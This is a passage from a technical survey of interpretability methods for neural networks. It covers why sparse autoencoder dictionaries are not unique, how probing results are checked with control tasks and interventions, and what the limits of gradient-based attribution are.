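Sparsity rules out most remixings of the latents. If a typical activation uses 40 latents out of thousands, an arbitrary rotation of the code would activate nearly all of them and raise the sparsity penalty. But a low loss shows only that the dictionary describes the activations accurately with few active latents. Other dictionaries may do so equally well, and the one with the lowest loss may not match the concepts that a person would distinguish or that the network's later layers use separately.

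*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains the second possibility with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active latents, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine has one latent for each combination, so it needs only one, "blue square". If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the strengths of the active latents add up to 2 in the six-latent code and √2, about 1.41, in the nine-latent code. Both codes reconstruct the coloured shapes perfectly, so the penalty favours the nine-latent code for its lower total, even when colour and shape vary independently. A researcher who wanted to suppress blue would edit one latent in the smaller dictionary but three in the larger one, which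 has no single latent for blue.

To test whether this happens in practice, they trained eight sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents. They compared dictionaries by moving latents from a larger one into a smaller one. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smallest (1 means the same direction). One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such latents to the smaller dictionary tended to improve its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. The remaining latents overlapped with existing ones, and some resembled several of them at once, as "blue square" resembles "blue" and "square".

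Leask and colleagues then trained another sparse autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 latents, to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, the language model GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so many latents may also contain something that the breakdown missed. Reconstruction error fell with every increase in dictionary size, with no natural stopping point. They advise choosing a size to suit the task.

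None of these comparisons can show which dictionary is correct, since nobody knows GPT-2's true concepts. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this problem by using synthetic data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, made each artificial activation a sum of about 20 of them, and gave four types of sparse autoencoder the right dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as concepts are in real text, all four types reconstructed the activations equally well, explaining 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the true directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%. Almost all the directions those three recovered were among the most common.

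The result is also evidence that the data can sometimes be enough to recover the correct directions. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions, while BatchTopK, another type of sparse autoencoder, recovered only 3. TopK's stricter sparsity rule, which requires exactly the same number of active latents for every input, was enough to find them. With real activations, however, a researcher can't check which rule is right.

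### Descriptions that fit random networks

People usually judge latents by whether they make sense, and when there are tens of thousands, they leave the judging to a language model. One model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description. A model then uses the description to predict where the latent is active in new texts, and the latent's score is the accuracy of these predictions. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026), which studies a network built with few active neurons, scores the neurons themselves this way and reports 0.866 for its main model and 0.565 for a small ordinary one, where guessing scores 0.5.

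A high score means that the description predicts when a unit is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether it is also evidence of what the network has learned. They randomized the weights of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomized networks. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model described 100 latents from each. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The gap was wider in the smallest models, in line with earlier work on single-layer networks. As a control, they gave a trained network a new random vector for every occurrence of every token. This destroyed the link between words and activations, and the scores dropped close to chance.

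The control suggests that the high scores come from latents that respond to a single word. A random network has learned nothing, but it still gives the same word similar activations each time, so a latent can respond to that word and have an accurate description. Heap and colleagues found evidence for this by measuring how many different tokens each latent responded to. In trained networks the range widened in later layers, while in random networks most latents responded to only one token or a few. They stress that sparse autoencoders may well capture learned structure in trained networks, and that only the average description score fails to show it.

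Korznikov and colleagues applied a related test to a trained Gemma model. They forced every direction in the dictionary to stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8) and trained the rest as usual. The description score was 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal dictionary. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component from training that is 0.6 of its length. Fixing the directions completely is a cleaner control, and it reduced performance more. A dictionary with fixed directions explained 58% of the variance, whereas a normal one explained 85%.

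### Many circuits in one small network

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a particular behaviour. The components are real parts of the network, so there is no second model to fit, but researchers still need evidence for which parts belong to the circuit and what each one does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked how many circuits and accounts of them would pass the usual tests, using networks small enough to check every possibility.

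Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They deleted neurons and connections in every possible combination and ran what was left as a separate network. Of the resulting circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value matched the neuron's activation on every input. They found 45,543 consistent readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

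These counts treat two circuits as distinct even if they differ by only one connection. But the readings can also describe different algorithms. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". When both inputs are 1, the first method has an intermediate value of 1 for "A or B", while both intermediate values in the second are 0. Anyone planning to edit an intermediate value needs to know which of these quantities the network computes.

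As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any valid circuit for the earlier layers could continue into each of these, so the complete network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. They acknowledge that language models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should explain why.

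### Matching a network to an algorithm

The tests so far delete parts of a network and check its output. Causal abstraction is a stricter standard because it compares interventions on the network with interventions on a proposed algorithm. A researcher specifies the algorithm, its intermediate variables, and a map from each state of the network to values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then applying the map gives the same result as applying the map and then making the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

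Researchers test this by swapping values between runs. For example, the text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". A proposed algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the second sentence opens with the first or the second of the two names. The researcher runs the network on this text and replaces the part of the activation that supposedly holds the variable with the same part from a text whose second sentence opens with the first name. With the variable changed in this way, the algorithm predicts "Kristi". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

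A perfect score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is unique either. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network and found 159 ways of matching them to groups of neurons with a score of 100%, including some for each algorithm. This is harmless for some purposes, since all 159 correctly predict the effects of the swaps in the test. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but give the same predictions. But the choice of explanation matters for an edit that the test didn't include. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

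In those experiments each variable had to correspond to its own group of neurons. Most recent work instead lets a variable lie along any directions in the activation, and trains a rotation to find them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any invertible function. They proved that any algorithm that computes the task is then an abstraction of any network, for swaps between real runs, under five assumptions:

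1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. If every input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation and use it to set the algorithm's variable. After a swap, the map can produce an activation that leads to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then computes the algorithm, while the network only encodes inputs and turns activations into outputs.

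Maps of this kind can be learned. Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on Pythia models for the task with the two names. The maps matched the algorithm perfectly in networks with random weights, which cannot do the task, so the match doesn't depend on the fifth assumption. In a smaller network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps fitted much worse at the third layer than at the first, a gap that would normally suggest where the network stores a variable. The gap disappeared with nonlinear maps.

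One reply is to restrict the map to rotations and other linear functions that preserve distances. With this restriction, the map's accuracy on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and was near perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues find the pattern suggestive but say they can't justify the restriction formally. Other research has found concepts that networks store nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss. A linear map was also sometimes more accurate than the network, so the map itself may have learned part of the task.

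Another reply is to require that the map work on inputs unlike those it was trained on. The theorem shows that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map with one set of names and tested it with another, accuracy was low. This failure had not appeared on new sentences with familiar names. The test is easier to defend than a ban on nonlinear maps because it doesn't depend on a theory of how networks store information. It can rule out a map that has memorised its examples, but two maps that both pass could still imply different algorithms.

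### How much identification a task needs

A researcher doesn't always need a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues propose matching the strength of identification to the use:

| Use | Identification required | What may remain mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two classes | Up to an affine map | All the coordinates, if the mixing is linear and reversible |
| Steering | Up to a subspace for each concept | Coordinates within one concept's subspace |
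| Editing single facts | Down to single elements | Nothing, apart from order and scale |

An affine map multiplies the coordinates by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If z′ = Az + b and A is invertible, any linear classifier on z has an exact equivalent on z′:

w·z + c = (A⁻¹z′ − A⁻¹b)·w + c

The right-hand side is also a weighted sum of the coordinates of z′ plus a constant, so the two classifiers give every input the same score. In the example with speech and music, a probe for speech works equally well whether it reads u and v or s and d. A refusal probe can therefore be accurate even if no one knows which coordinates the network treats as separate.

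Steering needs more, because changing s alters speech and music together. Knowing a subspace that holds only the target concept is enough, even if the coordinates inside it are still mixed. This limits the side effects, but the researcher still needs examples to choose which direction to push. Changing one fact while leaving related facts alone also requires separating the elements within the subspace. Joshi and colleagues treat these levels as a starting point and leave open what the weakest sufficient level is in practice.

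Korznikov and colleagues' experiments suggest that labelled examples can partly make up for not having identified which internal variable represents a concept. Their benchmark tests edits to facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The method learns from examples which latents' values to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris". Normal dictionaries scored about 0.72 to 0.74, and dictionaries whose directions were fixed at random still scored 0.57 to 0.62. The learned selection can combine many latents into a useful edit even if none of them represents a country or a language, so a successful edit is not evidence that any single latent does.

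## Probing studies and their causal checks

Probes avoid part of the identification problem because the researcher chooses the property in advance and supplies the labels. For example, a researcher can test whether a network's activations predict a word's part of speech without first working out which variables the network uses. The test does not show where the probe's accuracy comes from or whether the network uses the information. Researchers have developed separate checks for these two questions, and several recent studies found properties that a probe could predict from the activations but that the network's output did not seem to depend on.

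### Control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so a high score may reflect what the probe has learned more than what the network has computed. Hewitt and Liang proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) describes a control task as one that gives each distinct word the same random label in every context. For example, "run" might be labelled an adverb wherever it occurs. The labels have no linguistic content, so in Hewitt and Liang's view only the probe can learn them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural network probes of similar accuracy.

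Selectivity can mislead, however. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probing method that scored 94.28% on real part-of-speech tags and 74.48% on random ones, the control task. The small gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that a network's activations can't contain information about random labels. Activations usually encode the word's identity, which determines its random label, so a good score on the control task may come partly from the network.

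Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, also argue that control tasks can give biased estimates, and they propose a different comparison. They trained a language model on short programs that move a robot around a grid. The training text gave the robot's surroundings only at the start and end of each program. They then trained probes to read the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each intermediate command. For comparison, they trained new probes on the same activations, using labels from a world where the commands had swapped meanings, so that "turn right" turned the robot left. These labels are exactly as hard to compute from the commands as the real ones. If probes do better on the real labels, the advantage must come from what the model learned about the original grid world.

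Subtracting this baseline reversed one ranking. The largest probe was about 58% accurate on steps whose resulting state never appeared in the training text, and about 51% accurate on steps whose resulting state did. After the subtraction, these figures fell to about 7 and 15 points, so most of the raw accuracy came from the probe. The method needs an alternative world that would have produced different text. It doesn't work for a property such as part of speech, because it's hard to say what English would look like if "dog" were an adjective.

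Recent studies tend to design control labels to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole sequences of labels between inputs. On a task with two equally common answers, the control probes stayed at 50% while the real ones scored almost 100%.

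### Information, use and misrepresentation

A probe that passes such a control is evidence that the activations hold a property in a readable form. Two early studies warned against concluding more. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2021) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) removed a property from a model's activations and measured how its predictions changed. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the predictions depended on the property, although such a test is only as reliable as the removal.

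The philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, set out three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its input:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations can be wrong about the property on a particular input.

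A probe can establish the first. Let Z be the property, h the activation and H(Z) the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at h, measured in bits. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's expected cross-entropy loss, which penalizes confident wrong predictions, is at least H(Z | h). If Z has two equally likely values, H(Z) is 1 bit, so an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that h carries at least 0.8 bits about Z. This criterion is easy to satisfy because a flexible enough probe, like the maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem, can recover any property of the input when each input produces a different activation.

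To test the second criterion, Harding asks for an edit that makes probes for Z less certain but leaves the readings of probes for all other properties about the same. If the network then performs worse, it was using the information. The edit has to affect every plausible way in which later layers might read Z, because otherwise the network could go on reading Z in a way that the researcher's probe missed. It also has to preserve other properties. In "The man with the children [blank] at us", an edit that removes the information that "man" is singular might also disrupt the network's parse of the sentence. The network would then choose between "waves" and "wave" at random, and the researcher would wrongly attribute this to the loss of information about number. Researchers can test a few probes for each property but never all of them, and Harding accepts that representation will be a matter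 of degree.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activation and checks whether the output improves. Suppose a model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and it may have done so because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence. This test helps explain a particular error, beyond showing that a property matters in general.

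### A network that does not pass on the quotients it encodes

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, compared probes with edits on a task that has an obvious algorithm. A transformer receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and has to give the digit that N has at that position in base B. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod B means taking the remainder after division by B. In base 16, the number 255 has the digit 15 at positions 0 and 1, and 0 at position 2. The formula suggests a method in four steps: compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, take the remainder.

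Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer networks, each from different random starting weights, on pairs of N (0 to 999) and B (2 to 30). On pairs held out of training, the networks gave the exact answer 99.83% of the time on average. Darade and Thorat then fitted linear regressions to predict each quantity in the formula from the residual stream. The score R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

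| Quantity | Where it was most readable | R² | R² from the raw values of N, B and D | Most that training closed of the gap to a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B^D | Position of D, layer 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 98% |
| N/B^D, before and after rounding | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 33% |
| The answer | Second output position, layer 9 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 89% |

The quantities appeared roughly in the order of the formula. The position of D is a natural place for the division, because D is the last input before the output. A researcher with only the R² scores could reasonably conclude that the network computes the quotient at that position and passes it to the output.

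The last column, which compares each trained network with a copy with its random starting weights, gives a reason for doubt. The quotients could already be read fairly well from the untrained copies, and training closed at most a third of the remaining gap. A random network applies many nonlinear functions to its inputs, and a weighted sum of enough of them can probably approximate a quotient. The regression on the raw inputs, which scored only 0.50, couldn't have revealed this.

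Darade and Thorat tested the conclusion directly by editing the network. In a transformer, a position gets information from earlier positions through attention, so they first blocked the output positions from attending to the position of D. Blocking layer 0 alone did not change accuracy, but blocking layers 0 and 1 reduced it to 73%, and blocking every layer reduced it to 32%. Blocking only layers 4 to 9 left it at 99.75%. The output therefore relied mostly on information the position of D held in the very early layers, before the quotients were most readable.

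Blocking a route can put a network in an unusual state, so they also tried replacing what the route carries. They ran the network on a source prompt but had the output positions read the keys and values that D's position had produced for a donor prompt. Each donor differed from the source in one input and had a different correct answer.

| Donor differs in | Outputs that match the source's answer | Outputs that match the donor's answer |
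|---|---|---|
| N only | 100% | 0% |
| B only | 100% | 0% |
| D only | 0% | 99.84% |

Suppose the source has N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, which gives the answer 15, and the donor has N = 100 instead, which gives 6. If the output positions read a quotient from the position of D, they would receive 6.25 instead of 15.9 and the answer should change, but it never did. The route carried D and nothing about N or B that affected the output, although a probe could read quantities that depend on all three.

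The donors that differed only in N or B were essential because a quotient also depends on D, so a route that carried quotients would have passed the D test too. Someone who ran only that test would have seen the answer switch 99.84% of the time and might have taken this as confirmation of the four-step method.

A search for the attention links that the task needs found three reduced networks that kept only about 20% of the candidate links and still answered 93.4% of prompts correctly. In these networks, N, B and D reached the output mostly by separate routes, and all three networks shared 17 of the 18 connections that any of them used. What happens at the output positions is still unexplained. Darade and Thorat don't rule out that the network divides N by B^D there, so their result concerns where the quotient is used and doesn't show that the network never computes one.

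### Mismatches in both directions

An activation can also affect the output when a probe can read little from it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black shapes in simple images with 100% accuracy. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and gives each its own position. An extra position, the CLS token, gathers information from the whole image for the final answer. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the total count from each kind of position, and patched activations between images with different counts.

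| Position | Layers | Could a probe read the count? | Did patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches with a shape | Middle | Weakly | Yes |
| Patches with a shape | Final | Yes, with over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token | Middle | Yes, with about 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS token | Final | Yes | Yes |

In one test, the first image contained shapes A and B, and the second contained only A. Huang and Chang copied the middle-layer activation at A from the model's run on the first image into its run on the second. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2. Since A was in both images, the copied activation must have contained information about the rest of the first image.

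They tentatively explain the pattern by when the network reads each position. In the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the shapes to the CLS token, so a change at a shape affects the output. By the final layers this transfer is over, and the count can still be read at the shapes but no longer affects the output. Later layers keep writing to the CLS token and may overwrite a change made to it in the middle layers. The network may therefore use the same information later even if a patch has no effect.

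The evidence is weaker for activations that affect the output but are hard to decode. The dataset had about 750 training images and each activation has 768 numbers, so a linear probe could easily miss information. The middle-layer activations also seem to encode the count only roughly. When one image had three shapes and the other had one, patching the shape that both images shared raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3. The results come from a single network and 20 pairs of images.

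### Brackets and the place of the edit

A failed edit can also mean that the researcher edited the wrong place. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, such as ([{}]). Depth is the number of brackets still open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example. Distance is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, called the top of the stack.

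Probe predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The R² for distance was −0.17, worse than always guessing the average, so calling distance "decodable" overstates the result. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing a two-dimensional subspace for distance also had no effect, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the network doesn't need the depth and distance directions in the residual stream for its predictions.

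They got a different result when they removed the probes' directions from the vectors that determine where attention goes. Attention to the correct bracket, normally close to 1, fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They infer that the attention mechanism probably uses this information. Timing may explain the contrast. The probes read the output of the last layer, and if the other removals acted there too, they came after both attention steps and couldn't have changed them. The attention result isn't decisive either, because the removed subspaces had 8 to 32 dimensions in a 64-dimensional network, and removing that many can be disruptive whatever they contain. In the residual stream, removing a random eight-dimensional subspace caused a 48.5-point drop.

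### Syntax probes in 32 models

Probes could still be useful without any claim about mechanism if models with better probe scores also behaved better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested this for English grammar with 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. The study used three kinds of probe to predict each sentence's grammatical tree, which shows which word depends on which. It measured behaviour on a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of slightly different sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

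Across the whole benchmark, none of the three probes predicted which models would do well. The best accounted for about 5% of the variation between models, which was not statistically significant. When the 13 grammatical phenomena were tested separately, the only significant result was for agreement between words such as "herself" and the nouns they refer to, and only for two of the probes. Even that may be a coincidence, because a control probe that Agarwal and colleagues trained on similarities between word meanings, which have little to do with grammar, significantly predicted performance on irregular word forms.

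They then looked at individual sentences. Knowing that the verb depends on "keys" should help a model choose between "the keys to the cabinet are" and "the keys to the cabinet is". They compared whether the probe found the relevant link with whether the model chose correctly. In three of the four difficult test sets, the two results matched in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models.

The study covered 32 models, so its regression could have missed a modest relationship. It also didn't edit the models' internals, so it can't show whether any model uses the syntax trees that probes recover. Its results are still evidence against using a syntax probe's score as a substitute for testing a model's grammar.

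### Latent reasoning and matched controls

Claims about mechanisms often concern one feature of a model's design. The natural check is to compare the model with one that lacks the feature but is otherwise as similar as possible. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) applied this check to latent reasoning models in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*. Before answering, these models produce a few vectors, called latent thoughts, and feed each one back in as the next input instead of writing out their reasoning.

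Earlier researchers had found suggestive patterns in two such models. One, Coconut, solves puzzles about which nodes in a graph connect to which. With each latent thought, it gave more probability to nodes that lead to the target and less to the others. Its researchers took this as evidence of breadth-first search, which examines all the options at one depth before going deeper. In the other, CODI, researchers decoded intermediate results of arithmetic problems from the latent thoughts and interpreted the thoughts as a scratchpad.

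Aswal and colleagues trained a control with the same format and training schedule as Coconut, but with fixed learned tokens in place of the latent thoughts. Nothing feeds back, so the control can't search that way. It still showed the same shift in probability towards the correct nodes. On arithmetic, they could decode intermediate results from the control more often overall than from CODI.

Other comparisons narrowed down the source of the search pattern. GPT-2 didn't show it without training on the puzzles, so the measurement doesn't create the pattern in every model. A version of Coconut that kept the feedback but mixed up the training stages showed the reverse pattern, with probabilities that started high and fell with depth. CODI, which has feedback but not Coconut's training schedule, showed the pattern only weakly. In these models, the schedule seems to matter more than the feedback.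 In a repeat with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the control again reproduced the pattern, but mixing the stages no longer reversed it.

They also measured accuracy in the GPT-2 models after removing the latent thoughts, or the tokens that replaced them in the control.

| Model | Graph puzzles: intact → removed | Arithmetic: intact → removed |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% → 97.8% | 35.7% → 7.7% |
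| Coconut, mixed training stages | 96.0% → 91.8% | 30.8% → 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% → 80.0% | 41.8% → 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% → 95.6% | 26.4% → 21.4% |

Coconut appeared to search on the graph puzzles, where removing its latent thoughts made almost no difference. The thoughts could still have influence when they are present, since a model may solve the puzzle another way without them. Aswal and colleagues therefore amplified the latent thoughts along the directions to which the model's error was most sensitive. Strong amplification along these directions changed Coconut's answers to the graph puzzles significantly more often than amplification along random directions. Aswal and colleagues conclude that influence is a matter of degree, which a test that only removes the thoughts can miss.

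### Where reading and editing agreed

Reading a network's activations and editing them have also supported the same conclusion. In a well-known case, *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on transcripts of Othello games, which list the moves but never show the board. Li and colleagues used nonlinear probes to read the state of each square from the network's activations, then edited the activations until the probes' output matched a different board. The network's predictions changed to moves legal on the new board. Jin and Rinard cite the work as evidence that the network developed an internal representation of the board.

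The inference was good because the rules of Othello specify which moves are legal on any board, so the researchers could predict in detail how each edit should change the output before they ran it. An edit that only disrupted the network would probably not have produced the right set of moves. The board was also relevant to the network's task, since the legality of a move depends on it. The base-digit network, however, did not have to compute a quotient at the position of D, because N, B and D could reach the output separately.

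The bracket networks provide a second case in which observation agreed with intervention. When they predicted a closing bracket, the second layer gave the top of the stack an attention weight of at least 0.98, compared with about 0.013 under equal attention. In the harder versions of the task, blocking that one link reduced accuracy on distant pairs of brackets by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random link reduced it by 1.4. The attention weight was a better guide to the edit's effect than a probe's output because the network uses the weight to determine how much information passes from one position to another, whereas no later layer receives the probe's output.

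Sharma and colleagues also probed the residual stream for the top of the stack. The probe identified it with 100% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction had a far smaller effect than blocking the link. One separately trained network solved the task with attention in its first layer instead, so an edit that works in one network may not work in another that behaves the same way.

### What each check rules out

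The four kinds of check answer different objections to a probing result.

| Check | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Control task: the same probe with random, shuffled or swapped labels | The probe would have scored as well on labels that have nothing to do with the property | Whether training created the information, and whether the network uses it |
| Untrained network: the same probe with random weights | The architecture and the inputs alone make the property equally readable | Whether what training added affects the output or is a by-product |
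| Matched control model: the same training without the proposed mechanism | If the control shows the same pattern: the pattern is specific to the mechanism. If it doesn't: the features that the two models share are enough to produce it | Whether the pattern affects the output in either model |
| Intervention: a change to the activation | The activation has no effect on the output under the conditions of the test | Which of the things the activation encodes was responsible, unless the edit changes them one at a time |

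A high probe score in an untrained network shows that training wasn't necessary to make the property readable, but the trained network may still use it. In the base-digit task, a probe should be able to read D at its own position before any training, because D is the token there. D was also exactly the information that the trained networks used from that position to produce their output.

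## Attribution methods and the edits they predict

A probe can pick up information that the network ignores, because no later layer receives the probe's output. Attribution methods avoid this problem by using the network's own later layers. They score each input or activation by its contribution to an output, usually using gradients. A gradient gives the exact effect of a vanishingly small edit, which places it on Pearl's second level. Whether it also predicts the effects of the large edits that researchers want to make depends on how the network responds to edits of intermediate size.

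### Gradients and saturation

Let F(h) be the output when someone sets an activation to h and lets the rest of the computation run. The gradient is the effect per unit of a change ε, as ε shrinks to zero:

F′(h) = lim [F(h + ε) − F(h)] / ε

Both terms in the brackets describe interventions with the prompt held fixed, so a common cause can't create a gradient the way it creates a correlation. In the invented network whose later layers ignored h, a probe on h predicted refusal well, but the gradient with respect to h would be exactly 0. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives them for every activation at once and takes about as much computation as a few ordinary runs.

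A large edit can have an effect even where the gradient is 0. Take f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 2. A small change to x in either direction leaves the output at 1, so the gradient is 0, but setting x to 0 lowers the output by 1. Parts of a transformer behave similarly. When an attention head already gives almost all its weight to one token, small changes to its attention scores have hardly any effect, but a large change can move the weight to another token.

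Even so, gradients can predict the effects of edits much better than probes can. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) used both to predict the effects of ablating single latents of sparse autoencoders. The gradient-based predictions had the same sign as the real effect far more often than the probe-based ones.

### Integrated gradients and the choice of baseline

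The method of integrated gradients deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x. The score for coordinate j is

IG_j = (x_j − x′_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂_j f(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, which is how much the output would drop if x were set to 0. With a baseline of 1, the gradient is 0 along the whole line, so the score is 0. This is also correct, because setting x to 1 doesn't change the output. A baseline of 0.5 gives a score of 0.5. Each score is the effect of replacing x with the baseline, so "x contributed 1" is incomplete without the baseline.

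With a single input, the score always equals f(x) − f(x′). With several, the scores add up to the effect of replacing all the inputs together, and an individual score need not match the effect of replacing that input alone. Two small functions show the difference:

| | f(x, y) = x · y | f(x, y) = min(x + y, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Output at the baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients for x and y | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
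| Change from setting only x to 0 | −1 | 0 |

Both x and y are necessary in the product, but either alone is enough in the capped sum. Integrated gradients splits the credit equally in both cases, so anyone who treated the score as a forecast would expect a drop of 0.5 from removing one input, which is wrong for both functions.

### Saliency maps and random weights

For image models, researchers often display attribution scores as a saliency map, a picture in which the highest-scoring pixels are the brightest. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer and working backwards. In another they trained a network on shuffled labels. A map that explains what the trained network does should change in both tests.

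Randomising the network's higher layers changed the plain gradient maps but had almost no effect on those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network. The guided backpropagation maps looked convincing because they outlined the objects in the picture, but an edge detector does that too, without any information about the network.

The tests can rule a method out, but passing them is only weak evidence that a method is good. For example, the gradient of min(x, 1) at x = 2 depends entirely on the function, as the tests require, but it is zero, so it fails to predict that the output drops from 1 to 0 when x is changed to 0.

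### A theorem about complete and linear methods

The failure in the table is an instance of a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on every attribution method with two properties:

- **Complete:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

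Integrated gradients has both properties. So does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

Suppose a user has two hypotheses about how the output responds when one feature moves within a small range around its present value. For example, the output may rise with the feature or fall. The user has to choose between them from the attribution scores alone. Let specificity be the chance of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the chance of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that

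specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin already achieves equality, so no way of using the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing.

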